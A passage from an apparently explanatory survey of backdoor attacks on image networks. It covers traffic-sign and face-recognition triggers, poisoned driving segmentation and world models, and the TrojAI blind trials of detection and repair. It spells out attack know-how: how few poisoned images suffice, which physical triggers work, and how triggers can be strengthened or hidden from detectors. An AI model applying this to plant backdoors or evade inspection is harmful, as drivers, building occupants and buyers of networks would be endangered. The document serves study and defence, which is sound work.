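| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three networks would pass a buyer's tests. The overall figures support this, especially for the yellow square and the flower. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell in all three networks, by 12 points in the one with the bomb trigger. A buyer who checked each type of sign separately and knew how accurate a network without a backdoor could be might have become suspicious. There was only one network per trigger, so some of the drop may be ordinary variation between training runs.

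In another version, any sign with the trigger got a random wrong label. The resulting network classified 1.3% of signs with a yellow square correctly. The network without the backdoor classified 82.0% of them correctly, compared with 90.0% without the square. Covering part of a sign therefore lowers accuracy even without a backdoor, and the backdoor accounts for the rest of the drop.

Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Its training data had contained only digital triggers, so the photograph tested whether a physical note could also activate the backdoor. The 95% is the network's score for that single photograph and doesn't measure how often the attack would work at other distances, in rain or from a moving car.

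### How training teaches a network two rules

The attacker has to build the backdoor into the network's existing layers, because the buyer would notice any added parts. Without this constraint, the attacker could simply add a second network that looks only for the yellow square, and a final layer that changes the label whenever the second network finds one.

Training can do this because it treats every label as correct. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the quantity that training minimises as

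$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights. The first sum covers the $n$ clean pictures $x_i$ with their true labels $y_i$, and the second covers the $m$ poisoned pictures $x'_j$, which all have the attacker's label $y_t$. The penalty $\ell$ is large when the network gives a low probability to the label in the file. In these experiments, it is the negative logarithm of that probability.

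Suppose the training data contains 1,000 pictures of stop signs, and 100 of them have a yellow square and the label "speed limit". At first the square doesn't affect the network's output, and every stop sign gets a probability of 98.2% for "stop" and 1.8% for "speed limit". Each picture without the square adds a penalty of 0.018 and each picture with it adds 4.02, for a total of about 418.

Training could lower this total by making the network less sure about stop signs in general. Since 10% of the labels are "speed limit", the total would be lowest this way if the network gave that label a probability of 10% every time. The total would fall to about 325, but the clean pictures would contribute more to it than before, and the network would still label every sign "stop".

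Strengthening the connection between the yellow square and the label "speed limit" works much better. The clean pictures contain no square, so this connection multiplies a zero and has no effect on their scores. It can grow until the network gives the poisoned pictures a 98.2% probability of "speed limit", which brings the total down to about 18. The network now follows one rule for ordinary stop signs and another for stop signs with a yellow square.

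A real network has to learn to detect yellow squares during training, by combining the outputs of earlier layers. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded to the trigger. They found no such filters in the first layer of the sign networks, which they think is partly because signs, and therefore triggers, appear at many sizes and angles. Instead, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

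Somebody watching the training would see little sign of the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues plotted the penalty on clean pictures during training, and the curve for a poisoned network closely followed that for an unpoisoned one. The backdoor also took hold at a range of learning rates (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights), including those that made the network accurate on clean pictures.

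### From American signs to Swedish ones

A company that downloads a finished network often keeps the convolutional layers, which detect shapes useful for many tasks, and retrains only the layers after them. To simulate this, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs, replaced its last three layers, and trained the new ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five categories.

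On Swedish signs without the trigger, the backdoored network was 74.9% accurate and a clean network was 72.7% accurate, so a customer comparing the two would have chosen the backdoored one. When the signs had the trigger on them, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the clean network's fell only to 70.2%.

The attacker can strengthen the effect before uploading the network by multiplying the weights that lead into the three groups of trigger neurons. With a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger, about 25 points below the honest network, and to 68.3% on ordinary signs. The 25% drop in the abstract of *BadNets* seems to come from this result, though the abstract doesn't mention the strengthening. With a factor of 100, accuracy was 30.8% on signs with the trigger and 59.4% on ordinary signs, and few customers would keep such an inaccurate network.

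The backdoor therefore survived in a weaker form. The original backdoor made the network classify stop signs as speed limits. The retrained network makes more mistakes when the trigger is present, but the attacker can no longer choose which ones, because the layers that connected the trigger neurons to "speed limit" are gone. Gu and colleagues count any such loss of accuracy as a successful attack. They also kept all the convolutional layers fixed, as several popular tutorials recommend, so they did not test what happens when a customer retrains the whole network. To keep control of the label, an attacker needs a backdoor designed for the customer's new categories, like the incomplete one in *Regula Sub-rosa*.

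### Glasses that open a door

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, which appeared in the same year as *BadNets*. In their scenario, an office has replaced staff badges with face recognition, and an insider wants the system to mistake them for a colleague who has access to more rooms. The insider can slip a few pictures into the training data, but doesn't know what kind of network the company uses and hasn't seen the rest of the data.

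Adding five poisoned pictures to a clean training set of about 600,000 was enough to create a backdoor that responds to inputs resembling one particular picture. A backdoor that responds to a pattern that can be added to many different pictures took about 50 poisoned pictures, or one for every 12,000 clean ones, and worked more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues call earlier poisoning attacks impractical because they needed much more poisoned data, in some cases about 20% of the training set. One dishonest employee on the data collection team could add 50 pictures.

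They also report that the attack works in front of a camera, with ordinary reading glasses as the trigger. Different people wearing the glasses could pass for the target from different angles, while a different pair of glasses had no effect. The attacker needs this selectivity because if any glasses triggered the backdoor, the first employee wearing a pair would expose it.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the attack that uses a specific pair of sunglasses. It used a different network, DeepID, and faces from YouTube videos, with the sunglasses digitally added to the faces of 180 people. The network identified anyone wearing them as the target and still recognised people without them. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on a peculiarity of one network, though digital sunglasses are an easier test than real ones because they look almost the same in every picture.

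### Stickers, tattoos and earrings

Wenger and colleagues tested how well real objects work as triggers. They used a phone to photograph ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, without a trigger and with each of seven cheap objects on their faces or heads. They collected 535 clean pictures and 2,670 with a trigger. They took three networks already trained on faces, gave each a new last layer with ten outputs, one per volunteer, and retrained the last two layers. They repeated the attack with each volunteer as the target.

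The table shows the average attack success rate when a quarter of the training pictures were poisoned, with clean accuracy in brackets. Networks trained without poisoned pictures had a clean accuracy of 99% or 100%.

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
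| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

A network without a backdoor also identifies about 10% of the pictures with a trigger as the target, presumably because about a tenth of them show the target. The backdoor's real effect is therefore slightly smaller than the figures in the table. For earrings on ResNet50, for example, the overall rate of 58% means that the network misidentified about 53% of the pictures of the other nine people as the target.

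Wenger and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as negligible, which is true of sunglasses and of most triggers on VGG16, but several objects reduced the accuracy of the other two networks from nearly 100% to about 90%. In an office of ten people, a system that suddenly misidentified one picture in ten would attract attention, even if nobody suspected a backdoor.

Earrings worked badly as backdoor triggers because the networks depended mostly on features near the centre of the face and were much less sensitive to its edges. This limits an attacker's choice of objects, since the best ones sit in the middle of the face, where a guard is also most likely to notice them. Sunglasses are an exception because they are unlikely to seem strange.

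The attacker in this experiment had to poison 15–25% of the training data, compared with less than 0.01% in the attack Chen and colleagues describe. But the training set had only about 430 clean pictures, so the attacker needed about 75 to 145 poisoned ones, which is not so far from Chen and colleagues' 50. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question, but the number of poisoned pictures may matter more than their share. If so, comparing percentages overstates how much a large training set protects its owner.

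The assumption that the attacker has photographs of all ten people wearing the trigger is also strong, but Wenger and colleagues found that the attack still worked when the attacker could poison the pictures of only some of them. Networks that had learned the trigger from digitally edited pictures also responded to the real object, as the sign reader had done with the Post-it note, so an attacker could skip the photo sessions. A small experiment with nine kinds of object and a smiley sticker gave similar results. The attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images were both above 90% once a tenth of the data was poisoned.

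### Make-up and honest labels

A person can also wear a trigger that other people barely notice. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called MakeupAttack. In its illustration, the attacker adds subtle make-up to pictures of their own face and puts them into the training data under the victim's name. The trained network recognises the attacker's bare face correctly, so a routine check finds nothing wrong. When the attacker wears the make-up, the network identifies them as the victim.

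All the poisoned pictures described so far can be spotted because their labels are false. Anyone who looked at a stop sign labelled "speed limit", or at one person's face under another's name, could see the mistake, though finding 50 such pictures among 600,000 would take a lot of looking. Wahida and colleagues distinguish these attacks from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the pictures but not the labels. One such method hides features of one person's face inside a picture of another, so a reviewer who compared each face with its label would find nothing to correct.

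### Being taken for someone else, and not being recognised

Impersonation means that the system accepts a stranger as somebody with access, and evasion means that it fails to recognise an enrolled person. Impersonation could let an intruder through a door. Evasion could let somebody on a watch list pass a camera undetected, but on a phone it would only lock out the owner.

The glasses, tattoos and make-up are all meant for impersonation, but in a network that has to pick a name from a list, the same trigger can also help the wearer evade recognition. If a wanted person puts on the glasses and the network outputs an office worker's name, the system has accepted a false identity and failed to recognise the wanted person.

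These results don't transfer directly to phones. Wahida and colleagues distinguish identification, which looks for a face among many, from verification, which compares a face with one stored face. Wenger's networks do a simple form of identification, with ten names fixed during training. A phone does verification with a face embedding. Its network has no output for the owner's name, so an attacker who poisons the training data can't use that name as a label. The backdoor would have to change the embedding instead.

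In 2023, Zehavi and Shamir planted a backdoor in a face-recognition network without using any poisoned data. They edited only the weights of the network's last layer, so that it makes mistakes about people they had chosen and still works for everyone else.

The toy embeddings from the beginning of this reference illustrate how such an edit can work. The owner's embedding was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the stranger's was (0.6, 0, 0.8), too far apart for the phone to accept the stranger. They differ only along one direction, in which the second number goes up as the third goes down. If the edited last layer removes everything along that direction, both embeddings become (0.6, 0.4, 0.4). The distance between them is then zero, so the phone accepts the stranger.

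Evasion works in a similar way. Suppose two pictures of the same person produce the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their squared distance is 0.72, so the system accepts them as a match. The embeddings share only the first number. If the last layer sets that number to zero and the network then scales its output back to length one, as *FaceNet* does, the embeddings become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their squared distance is now 2, so the system rejects the match.

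If an embedding had only three numbers, removing a direction would also badly damage everyone else's embedding. Real embeddings have 128 numbers or more, so removing one direction hardly affects most pairs of people, who still differ in many others.

In this kind of attack, the chosen person's face is the trigger, so nobody has to wear anything that a guard at the door could notice. But the attacker must be able to change the network's weights and must choose the faces in advance.

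Researchers have also reported planting a backdoor in a finished network by changing very few of its stored bits. If an attacker changes them after the device has loaded the network into memory, a digital signature on the file doesn't reveal the change, because the file is still the same.

### Through a whole face-recognition system

Most of these experiments test one network by itself. In a complete system, one component finds the face in the image, and others may straighten it or check that it belongs to a living person, before a network computes the embedding. A trigger has to get through all of these steps. Sunglasses might stop the first component from finding the face, and straightening the image might distort a sticker.

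Wenger and colleagues tested one small part of this problem by adding the kinds of flaws that a camera's image processing can introduce, and the attack still worked. In 2025, Le Roux and colleagues studied complete face-recognition pipelines and found that a backdoor in a single component can compromise the whole system. Each component gives an attacker another network to tamper with, so adding more doesn't necessarily make a system safer.

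A phone is harder to attack than software that processes ordinary photographs. For example, a trigger such as a flat tattoo may not appear in the depth map that Face ID uses. None of the experiments with glasses, stickers or make-up described here unlocked a commercial phone or door.

### Erasing a car from the road

Research on driving has moved on from signs to networks that interpret the whole scene, such as segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three segmentation networks, using street scenes from two public collections. They assumed an attacker who can change a small part of the training pictures and their labels but has no access to the victim's network. The attacker trains a substitute network and uses it to choose a trigger.

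The table shows results for BDD100K, one of the collections. The figures in brackets measure performance on ordinary pictures as the overlap between the areas marked by the network and the correct areas, averaged over all classes. A perfect match scores 1.

| Planted error | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – (0.63) | – (0.59) | – (0.61) |
| Car becomes person | 94% (0.63) | 91% (0.51) | 94% (0.57) |
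| Car becomes road | 94% (0.63) | 93% (0.58) | 91% (0.58) |
| Road becomes car | 98% (0.63) | 98% (0.50) | 96% (0.59) |
| Pavement becomes road | 93% (0.63) | 93% (0.49) | 91% (0.57) |

Zhang and colleagues say that the attacks largely preserve the networks' performance. This is clearly true for ConvNeXt-T, the most accurate of the three. In PSPNet, three of the four backdoors reduced the score by 0.08 or more, a drop that a careful buyer could notice.

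Most of the main results are about cars. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make the network label other things as road, the attack success rate was 75% for people on foot, 41% for riders and 1% for trains. They attribute the low rate for trains to how rarely trains appear in the training data, and they also find that the attack works better when the network's features for the two classes are already similar. The rates seem to be percentages of pixels, not of whole objects, so the network might still label part of each pedestrian correctly, and a car's braking software might react to that part.

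Some backdoors were very selective. One made the network label a car as road only if the car was red and had the trigger on it, and this worked about 90% of the time. A tester who found the trigger and tried it on a blue car would see nothing unusual.

Retraining on clean pictures weakened these backdoors without removing them. After ten rounds with 1% of the clean data, the success rate for making the network label cars as road fell only from 94% to 91%. With 10% of the data, it fell to 53%. A company with a reasonable amount of trustworthy data can therefore reduce the danger by retraining, but the network would still be dangerous.

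Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print the trigger and put it on a real object. However, the figures above come from digitally altered pictures, and some of the triggers were partly transparent. A printed sticker would have to work in changing light and at changing distances, and the single photograph of a Post-it note provides little evidence about whether it would.

### A rider who disappears from the forecast

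Some experimental driving systems use a video world model, a network that takes the last few camera frames and predicts the next ones. A second network then plans the car's path from the predicted frames. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor only in the world model.

The researchers used eight-frame clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In the poisoned clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, without the rider. The world model therefore learned that this rider vanishes and leaves a clear road. The attacker doesn't need to falsify a label or a driving command, and all the frames the network learns to predict are genuine.

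Even without poisoned training clips, the world model left the rider out of its prediction 18.8% of the time when the rider appeared in all four opening frames. With 5% of the clips poisoned, this rose to 92.5%. In 86.2% of the tests at that level, the rider disappeared and the planning network also planned to drive on when it should have slowed down or stopped. This combined failure occurred in 70.0% of tests with 2.5% of the clips poisoned and 12.5% with none poisoned. On ordinary clips, the poisoned models did slightly better than the unpoisoned one on both measures in Shuai and colleagues' main results, the quality of the predicted video and the accuracy of the planned path.

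A rider in blue also led to the dangerous outcome 24.6% of the time, and a yellow bicycle did so 31.4% of the time, both less often than the trigger. Shuai and colleagues take these lower rates as evidence that the network had learned to respond to the particular rider used as the trigger. Both rates are still at least about twice the 12.5% measured for the system without the backdoor. This comparison is rough, because the 12.5% comes from clips with the yellow rider, but it suggests that a maker who tested the system with many different cyclists might notice something wrong.

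A trigger like this can also appear by accident. A picture of a bomb is unlikely to end up on a stop sign by chance, but delivery riders in yellow are common in some cities. The backdoor could therefore endanger people even when the attacker is not nearby, and the maker could also discover it during its own test drives.

Shuai and colleagues tested one driving system and one trigger, which they inserted into the video digitally. They used recordings, so the planned path did not affect the later frames. A moving car would make a new prediction every fraction of a second as the rider came closer, and the experiment could not test whether one of those later predictions would include the rider in time for the car to brake.

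## Blind trials of backdoor detection and removal

Unlike the experimenters in the previous section, a buyer has to judge a network without knowing whether it has been tampered with. The main evidence on how well this can be done comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how teams from universities and companies wrote software to inspect networks from 2020, and how NIST ran it on networks the teams had never seen.

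### How the trials worked

Over the whole programme, the evaluators trained 19,264 networks for tasks such as classifying images, answering questions and spotting malware. About half had a backdoor. In most rounds, the evaluators split the networks into three sets. The teams developed their detectors on the training set and were told which of its networks had backdoors. They then uploaded their software to NIST, which ran it on a test set the teams never saw, using machines without internet access. Teams could try again about every 12 hours, so NIST used the third set, the holdout set, to check whether they had used these repeated attempts to tune their detectors to the test set.

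The early image rounds used traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The evaluators planted backdoors by adding a coloured polygon to the sign or the background and changing the label. In some networks, the trigger was instead a colour filter over the whole picture, like those in photo apps. A network could have up to four triggers, and many worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. To restrict a trigger to one type of sign, the evaluators also trained the network on correctly labelled pictures with the polygon on the wrong type.

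In two later rounds, which tested object detectors, a trigger could make the network miss an object, detect one that wasn't there, give an object the wrong label or put its box in the wrong place.

Each inspection program returned a probability that a network had a backdoor. NIST first scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, averaged over all networks. A program that always returns 50% scores 0.69, and NIST set the target at half of that. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean network a 90% probability of a backdoor scores 2.3 for that network, and giving it 100% scores infinity, so the teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities.

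NIST later switched to the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The table shows the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each of the two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters, and trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger.

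| Round | Task | Networks in test set | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classification | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | Classification | 144 | – | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | Classification | 288 | – | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | Classification | 288 | – | 0.93 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classification | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
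| February 2023 | Object detection | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

These are the best results, and some teams did much worse. In February 2021, one team's trigger inversion reached only 0.61.

Even a detector with a good AUC can give a buyer many false alarms. With an AUC of about 0.93, it might catch 85% of backdoored networks while flagging 15% of clean ones. That works reasonably well when half the networks have a backdoor, as in the trials. If only 100 out of 10,000 networks on the market had one, the detector would correctly flag 85 networks and wrongly flag 1,485 clean ones, so about one alarm in 18 would be genuine.

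### Looking for anomalies in the weights

The simplest form of weight analysis examines only the last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. Suppose a trigger makes the network label any sign as "speed limit". The row for that class must then respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, so it tends to have large positive weights. An inspector can add up the weights in each row and test whether one total is an outlier.

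For this, one of the TrojAI teams used Dixon's Q, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the full range. If the totals for five classes are 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 4.1, the gap is 2.5 and the range is 3.0, so Q is 0.83. If the last total were 1.9, Q would be 0.38. The inspector still needs a cut-off, because clean networks also vary, by amounts that depend on their design and training data. A large collection of networks known to be clean or backdoored helps to set it. The reasoning also depends on the trigger working on every class, so a backdoor that affects only stop signs may be harder to detect.

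Other teams used many more measurements:

1. They collected networks known to be clean or backdoored.
2. For each layer, they computed figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
3. They trained an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these figures.
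4. They computed the same figures for the suspect network and ran the classifier on them.

The method needs no images and is usually fast. One team's program took about ten minutes to process all the networks in a malware round, but 34 hours to process the object detectors of February 2023.

Weight analysis tends to become less accurate as networks get larger, because a small network needs large changes to individual weights to hold a backdoor, while a large one can spread it over many tiny changes. The analysis also gives the inspector only a probability that a backdoor exists. It doesn't reveal the trigger, so a buyer who confronts a supplier with the result has little evidence.

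### Detectors that overfitted to the trials

The 0.99 in September 2022 came from a method that uses the weights instead of summary figures. It keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate the known clean networks from the known backdoored ones, and fits a simple linear rule to them. The same method reached 0.96 on the object detectors of August 2022 but only 0.52 on those of February 2023, which is hardly better than guessing. The February round used more varied designs and images than the August round, which had two network designs and a single dataset.

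A change in how the evaluators made the networks also helped the method. In the early rounds, they trained each network from random starting weights. Later, they often took a public network and trained it a little further. This barely changes the weights, so an inspector can subtract the public network's weights and look for a backdoor in the small difference.

Networks in a separate contest, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, lacked this help because they started from random weights. On vision transformers that read German traffic signs, the linear method had an AUC of 0.44. The main difficulty is that the units in a layer have no fixed order. Two networks can perform the same calculation with their units arranged differently, so the 5,000th weight in one doesn't correspond to the 5,000th weight in the other. Sorting the weights in each layer by value before comparing them raised the AUC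 to 0.90.

On the vision transformers from TrojAI's September 2022 round, however, sorting the weights lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81. Those networks started training from the same weights, so the positions of their weights contained useful information that sorting discards. An inspector therefore has to know how a network was trained before deciding whether to sort, and a dishonest supplier has no reason to answer truthfully.

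NIST also ran detectors from each of three early image-classification rounds on networks from the other two. The February 2021 detectors from a team led by SRI International, a research institute, did well on networks from their own round but poorly on those from the two earlier rounds. Detectors from a team at Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers did better, and they worked on a wider range of networks with each round.

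Within a single round, that team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training set and badly on the hidden sets. A later version was somewhat less accurate on the training set but did better on the hidden sets. NIST found no team whose results were significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams probably hadn't worked out the answers through repeated submissions. The AUC figures are therefore fairly good evidence about networks made in the same way as those in the trials, but much weaker evidence about networks from an unknown supplier.

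Details unrelated to the trigger can also affect the results. In August 2022, the better detectors judged 94% of networks correctly if training had taken fewer than four passes through the data, and 75% if it had taken more. In September 2022, they were right about 76% of networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. The kinds of network that were hard to inspect varied between rounds. Less accurate object detectors were harder to judge in August 2022, and more accurate ones were harder in February 2023. The evaluators could also test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of settings. For one round, they estimated that there were about 900 million combinations, and they had around 300 networks.

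### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion began with Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. The inspector needs the network and some clean pictures, but no picture with the trigger. For each class $t$, a program searches for one small change that makes the network give that label to many different pictures. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, use a version of this search that they treat as equivalent:

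$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\ell(f(x+v),\,t) + \lambda\,\|v\|_1\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is a clean picture and $v$ is the change added to it. The penalty $\ell$ is large when the network's output isn't $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over the clean pictures. $\|v\|_1$ adds up the sizes of the pixel changes, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily large changes are penalized. The program starts from an arbitrary pattern, calculates how each pixel affects the total, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce that total. After many repetitions, it has a pattern that produces the label $t$ with little change to the picture.

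Such a pattern exists for every class, because a large enough change can turn any sign into any other. With a backdoor, a small change is enough, so the pattern for the attacker's class should be unusually small. Suppose a sign reader has nine classes and the search returns patterns of size 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68 and 71. The median is 60. The distances from it are 48, 8, 5, 2, 0, 2, 5, 8 and 11, and their median is 5. Multiplying that by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 7.4. The first pattern is 48 / 7.4 = 6.5 of these units below the median, far beyond the usual cut-off of 2. The next smallest, 52, is only 1.1 units below. The inspector would conclude that the network probably has a backdoor that produces the first label, and could look at the reconstructed pattern.

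Searching every class fully takes a long time. K-Arm, which one of the TrojAI teams developed, splits the search into short stages. After each stage, it mostly continues with the classes whose patterns are small or shrinking quickly, but it occasionally returns to the others in case it dropped the right one too early. This reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods, including Neural Cleanse.

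Object detectors are even harder to scan, because the search has to consider many boxes as well as many classes. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per network, while the rules of the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. The same team's ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds. It first tries to change all the boxes at once, then concentrates on those that respond most strongly. It also searches only for polygon triggers, because the team reasoned that a real-world attacker would probably use something like a sticker. This is sensible, but NIST's triggers were also polygons, so the restriction may have helped more in the trials than it would against an attacker who chose a different shape.

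Trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and consistent. A colour filter changes every pixel, so a search that favours small changes may miss it. Some methods look for such triggers by extending the search to the network's internal features. One of them, FeatureRE, detected backdoors with 93% accuracy in its developers' tests, but it did no better than chance against the sparse backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues. Attackers can also train a network to defeat the search. A TrojAI team demonstrated this with GRASP, a technique that changes how quickly the network's output varies around inputs with the trigger. The backdoor still works, but methods that follow the slope of the error have trouble finding it.

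### Weaknesses that nobody planted

If most speed-limit signs in an honest company's training pictures happen to stand in front of a yellow field, its network may learn to associate yellow with speed-limit signs. A yellow patch on a stop sign could then have much the same effect as the yellow square in the *BadNets* experiment. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. Their example is a network that associates cows with grass because most of its training pictures showed cows in fields.

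These weaknesses caused many false alarms in the trials. Trigger inversion finds a pattern that changes the network's answer, but it doesn't show whether the pattern works because somebody planted a backdoor or because the training data was unbalanced. Measuring how reliably the pattern works doesn't always distinguish the two. ODSCAN's developers found that patches could fool even networks without a backdoor on more than half the pictures. When they reconstructed real triggers, the imperfect copies often worked on only 50–70% of pictures.

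Ex-Ray, from the same team, instead compares how the patterns work inside the network. Suppose the search has found a pattern that makes the network label stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest group of neurons for which swapping their activity between ordinary pictures of the two signs also swaps the labels. These neurons represent the usual differences between the signs. It then finds the corresponding group for stop signs with and without the pattern. If the two groups overlap substantially, Ex-Ray classifies the pattern as natural, because it merely imitates features of a speed-limit sign. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. An attacker might be able to exploit this rule by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

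To make planted backdoors easier to distinguish from ordinary flaws, the evaluators trained their networks to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable and excluded networks that weren't accurate enough. A commercial network that hasn't had this training may have more natural weaknesses, so detectors could raise more false alarms on it than they did in the trials.

A car maker has to fix the weakness whether it was planted or accidental, because somebody who puts a yellow patch on a stop sign can exploit it either way. The origin matters to a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier is dishonest. An attacker who controls the training data could create an imbalance deliberately and later blame careless data collection.

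### What interpretability tools added

Interpretability tools are meant to show which parts of an input or a network produce an answer. One common technique, attribution, maps the pixels that mattered most by multiplying each pixel's value by how much the network's error would change if that pixel changed. In a backdoored network, the map for a picture with the trigger often highlights the trigger far more than the rest of the picture. A variant called integrated gradients averages the effect over a series of pictures that gradually change from a blank or average image to the real one.

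Somebody inspecting a network before use doesn't have a picture with the trigger, but in some cases attribution works without one. One TrojAI team inspected programs that had learned to move through a simple game world while avoiding lava. In the attribution map of the clean program they show, nearby lava counts against moving towards it. This negative influence is missing in the backdoored program, even though the trigger isn't present. A classifier trained on such differences reached an AUC of 0.99 in one round and 0.98 in a harder one, without any adjustment.

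Attribution may be less useful for driving. It reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on networks that detect malicious PDF files, but Reese and colleagues warn that it may not be suitable for object detection or segmentation, where triggers usually don't show up as clear anomalies. The attribution maps also depend on the choice of starting image.

Another team looked for groups of neurons that become active together and found unusual shortcuts between early and late layers in backdoored image networks. Inspectors can use these shortcuts as another sign of a backdoor, but not to learn what it does. A reconstructed trigger is often more informative because people can look at it and test it on new pictures. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many networks with little computation, then using trigger inversion to confirm whether the suspicious ones have backdoors.

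### Finding the sunglasses

A reconstructed trigger for a face-recognition network usually looks like a coloured smudge. An attacker is more likely to use something a person can wear, as in the experiments with glasses and bandanas. Raj and colleagues therefore tried to identify the actual object used as the trigger.

They trained 50 networks on faces from YouTube videos, each with a different trigger. The triggers were sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and false moustaches in various colours and shapes. They also collected pictures of 50 objects similar but not identical to the triggers. Their program first reconstructs a smudge, with an extra penalty that discourages ragged edges. It then finds the position and size at which each object in the collection best matches the smudge, pastes the object onto clean faces there, and ranks the objects by how often the network gives the attacker's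 label.

In 74% of cases, the method ranked an object of the right type and colour among its top five. A brute-force search that tried every object in many positions and sizes did so in 56%. After the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the method's rate fell to 68% and brute force's to 38%, so using the smudge gave a larger advantage when there were more candidates. When the trigger was a combination of two objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, the method found the right pair in only two of ten networks, and brute force never did.

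In these tests, the program did not have to determine whether the network had a backdoor or which person the attacker wanted to impersonate. It also had a collection containing the kind of object used as the trigger. It could not have identified a tattoo, for example, because the collection had none.

Deciding whether a network had a backdoor at all was harder. Raj and colleagues tested ten clean and ten backdoored networks, and flagged a network if any object fooled it more than 80% of the time. They report that this caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. They interpret the false alarms as a sign that the method can find unintended backdoors. That may be true, but a buyer who rejected every flagged network would reject half of the clean ones.

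Wahida and colleagues propose checking the pictures instead of the network. In their system, TrueBiometric, five vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, vote on whether a picture of a face contains a possible trigger. The system applies this check both to training pictures and to the faces that later appear in front of the camera. If at least three models agree that a picture is suspicious, the system adds a small amount of calculated noise $\delta$ to it, so that

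$$f(x+\delta)=y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $y$ is the person's true identity and ε limits the size of the change. A legitimate user whom the models flag by mistake should therefore still get in.

Voting helps if the models make different mistakes. Five models that are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, would have a correct majority 99% of the time. But if one model classifies subtle make-up as harmless, the others may well do the same, and the vote would then add little. The formula for the noise also needs the person's true identity. Training pictures are labelled with it, but it is unclear how the formula would be applied at a door, where the system has yet to identify the person.

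Wahida and colleagues report that TrueBiometric detected and corrected poisoned images with 100% accuracy on three datasets. The developers ran this test themselves, whereas TrojAI's detectors were tested on hidden networks made by others. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that TrueBiometric is better than detectors with an AUC of 0.93.

### Removing a backdoor

Discarding every suspicious network would be expensive, so in its later years TrojAI also tested ways to repair them. NIST scored each repair with a measure called fidelity:

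$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ the clean accuracy. If a repair reduces attack success from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy from 97% to 87.3%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a network that never had a backdoor, only the second fraction counts.

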